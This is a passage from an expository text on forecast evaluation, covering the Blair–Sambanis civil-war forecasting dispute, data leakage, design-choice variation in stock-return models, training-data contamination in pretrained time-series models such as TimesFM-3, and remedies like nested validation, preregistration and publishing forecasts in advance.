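Political scientists who forecast civil wars have examined one another's test results unusually closely. *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) proposed a model based on theories of how conflicts escalate. The paper reported an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months ahead, and found that the model beat four alternatives that were more mechanical.

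The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of wars a model correctly predicts against its rate of false alarms as the forecaster lowers the probability threshold for classifying a country as at risk. The empirical curve uses the model's actual ranking of the cases and rises in steps, one for each war. A smoothed curve replaces the steps with a continuous line based on an assumed statistical distribution.

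Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found that the ranking in Blair and Sambanis's model comparison depended entirely on smoothing. Several alternatives beat the escalation model on the empirical, unsmoothed curves that most of the literature uses. They also reported that Blair and Sambanis had implemented two of the comparison models incorrectly, and had scored their forecasts for the first half of 2016 against ongoing wars instead of new ones.

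Blair and Sambanis (2021) rejected the criticism in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* They argued that all of their critics' conclusions depended on the choice of curve, which they called a minor technical question and a subjective decision. They extended their analysis to other accuracy measures and specifications and reported that the escalation model did as well as the alternatives or better.

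Both curves are defensible. The empirical curve makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, while smoothing may reduce noise when there are few wars. But the six-month test data contain only 11 new wars. Each war accounts for 1/11 of the empirical AUC, so moving one war from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom lowers the model's AUC by about 0.09.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) reports a 95 percent interval of 0.66 to 0.95 around the smoothed AUC of 0.85. Even with smoothed curves, the escalation model was not significantly better than any of the four alternatives, with one-sided p-values from 0.14 to 0.34. Eleven wars are too few to settle the ranking with either curve, so the choice of curve could reverse it.

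### Leakage

Leakage is a false link between predictors and outcomes that comes from how a researcher collected, sampled or prepared the data. Like ex post tuning, it inflates accuracy, but a single mistaken run is enough to cause it. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that found such errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 articles in all. They sort the errors into eight types under three headings: poor separation of training and test data, predictors that the forecaster could not legitimately use, and test data that do not represent the cases of interest.

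They then did their own review of civil-war forecasting. Of the 124 articles they found, 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four reported that complex methods, such as random forests and boosting, beat logistic regression. After corrections, the complex methods were no better than logistic regression in three of the four, and in the other their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

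If leakage were unrelated to an article's conclusion, there would be a 1 in 495 chance that the four articles with leakage were exactly the four favorable ones. Leakage may have created the favorable results. Another possible explanation is that researchers look harder for mistakes when their own method does badly, as Boulesteix and colleagues described.

The article most relevant to forests is a 2016 comparison of a random forest with logistic regression by David Muchlinski and three co-authors. They filled in missing values for the training and test data together. If such a procedure uses the outcome as an input, a filled-in predictor can contain information about whether a war broke out. The journal had required them to post their data and code, and it later published Heuberger's replication, *Insufficiencies in Data Material* (2018). Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the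 four errors from the articles' text alone.

### How far design choices move stock-return results

The civil-war studies involve a handful of choices, but Minghui Chen, Matthias Hanauer and Tobias Kalsbach measured the effect of many at once in a 2024 study of US stock returns. They fitted more than 1,000 machine-learning models, varying the algorithm, the target, the selection of predictors and how they trained the models. For each model, they calculated the average return from buying the stocks with the highest forecasts and selling those with the lowest.

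The average return ranged from 0.13 to 1.98 percent a month, or about 1.6 to 24 percent a year before compounding and trading costs. The variation across design choices, which the researchers call the non-standard error, was 59 percent larger than the ordinary standard error, which comes from the limited sample. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, the total uncertainty is about 1.9 times the ordinary standard error.

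Some of this variation reflects real differences in quality, and Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach recommend some designs over others. They do not show that other researchers chose their designs by looking at test results. But anyone who does so has a wide range of results to choose from, and a reader of a single study sees only one of them.

### Pretrained models that may have seen the answers

Pretrained forecasting models bring a newer version of the problem. TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial datasets, but others were trained on real time series. On August 31, 2026, Google released one of these, TimesFM-3, which has about 330 million parameters. Its training data contain more than a trillion points, including Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022 and artificial series.

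A pseudo-out-of-sample exercise does not work properly for a pretrained model. A researcher can give the model only the data up to 2007 and ask for a forecast of 2008, but its parameters already reflect later years. Its training data may have included the test series itself or related series that moved with it, such as searches for unemployment benefits. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit by Meyer and co-authors of 401 datasets that developers had used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6 percent of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1 percent could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

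Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this by simulating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. On September 8, 2026, before producing any forecasts, they fixed a protocol that specified the processes, series lengths, methods, accuracy measures, tests and five hypotheses. They compared TimesFM-3 with standard statistical methods, including automatic versions of ARIMA (a family of autoregressive models) and exponential smoothing, but not with a random forest.

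| Expectation in the protocol | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Statistical methods win when their model is the true one, most clearly for short series | Not supported |
| TimesFM-3 wins when none of the statistical models is true | Partly supported |
| With changing volatility, the two are equally accurate but the statistical intervals are too narrow | Partly supported |
| A combination of statistical methods beats each one separately | Contradicted |
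| All 80 percent intervals are too narrow, and TimesFM-3's get worse at longer horizons | Not supported |

None of the five expectations held fully, and a researcher without a frozen protocol could easily have rewritten them to match the results. But the protocol gave no rules for deciding when a hypothesis had failed, so the verdicts are judgments. Ebrahim and colleagues also say that they added the study's best-known figure after the results. It shows that TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the best method's in any scenario, while every statistical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's in some scenario. To check this figure for selection bias, Ebrahim and colleagues chose the best method on half of the simulated series and measured the ratio on the other half, which gave 1.32.

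Tests on artificial series do not show how TimesFM-3 performs on real ones, and the model had trained partly on artificial series that may resemble those in the tests. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore added a test on 101 FRED-MD series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of the model's training data. They divided each method's mean absolute error by that of a simple seasonal rule within the training data. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.540 and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test covers only 18 months, so it includes little variety in economic conditions. They also used the August 2026 vintage, which may contain revisions that a forecaster in December 2024 did not have.

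### Remedies

The easiest remedy is nested validation, which means choosing the settings using only the training data. If 50 forests were equally accurate, choosing among them this way would produce an average apparent gain of zero, because luck in the validation data does not carry over to independent test data.

*Beyond IID* (2026) describes how the BeyondArena benchmark does this for 11 methods, including a random forest, on 142 datasets. When the task is to predict future cases, the organizers create several test periods by moving the cutoff date back. They train on everything before each cutoff and keep at least half of the data for training. For tuning, they split the training data again, also by time. Their experiments show that a suitable tuning split matters when the cases are not interchangeable.

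Nested validation covers only the choices that the computer makes. A researcher who has seen the test errors can still change the predictors, the target or the start date. The same problem develops more slowly with public benchmarks, as developers compare new methods on the same test sets year after year.

Preregistration, or recording the design before seeing the results, covers choices that people make. For a forest study, the record would need to list the data vintage, target, horizons, predictors, training window, test dates, accuracy measure, main comparison, package version, and either the settings or the tuning rule. It should also include the decision rules that Ebrahim and colleagues left out. The main limitation in macroeconomics is that the data already exist. Someone who registers a test on 1990 to 2019 in 2026 already knows when the recessions occurred and which methods did well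 in earlier studies. Registration prevents further searching, but this knowledge can still influence the design.

Reporting every specification is easier for researchers and more informative for readers. In the example with 144 versions, a plot of all 144 relative RMSEs would show whether the main result is typical. A relative RMSE of 0.95 is much weaker evidence for the method if the median version is at 0.99 than if it is at 0.95. White's and Hansen's tests also require the forecast errors from every version. Full reporting is hard to enforce, however, because nobody can check that a list of versions is complete.

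Kapoor and Narayanan propose a related tool, the model info sheet, in which researchers explain why their training and test data are separate, why each predictor is legitimate and why the test data represent the cases of interest. They argue that the sheets would have exposed all four leaks in the civil-war articles. Reviewers still need the code and data to check the answers, and enough expertise to recognize a bad one.

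Publishing forecasts before the outcome occurs is the best protection against both leakage and ex post tuning, because the outcome data do not yet exist. This holds for pretrained models too, whatever their training data contain. Blair and Sambanis registered a list of the 30 countries most at risk of civil war, and Beger and colleagues note that conflict researchers had been publishing such forecasts for years. The two sides still disagreed about how to score the forecasts, so the scoring rule should be published with them.

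Live evaluation is slow. In the earlier Diebold–Mariano example, establishing a modest difference in accuracy took more than 22 years of monthly forecasts. Forecasting many series shortens the wait only partly, because a single recession affects most of them at once. Sequential tests like the one Grob and colleagues use keep monthly checks valid, but researchers still have to wait for enough data.

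Selection can also distort comparisons of live forecasts. White describes a newsletter scam in which the sender tells half of the recipients that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again the next week only to those who received the correct forecast. If the sender starts with 1,024 people, one of them will have received ten correct forecasts after ten weeks. A team does something similar if it publishes forecasts from 50 forests under different names and later advertises the most accurate one. Competition organizers can prevent this by requiring each team to name one main entry in advance and by applying White's or Hansen's test to all entries.
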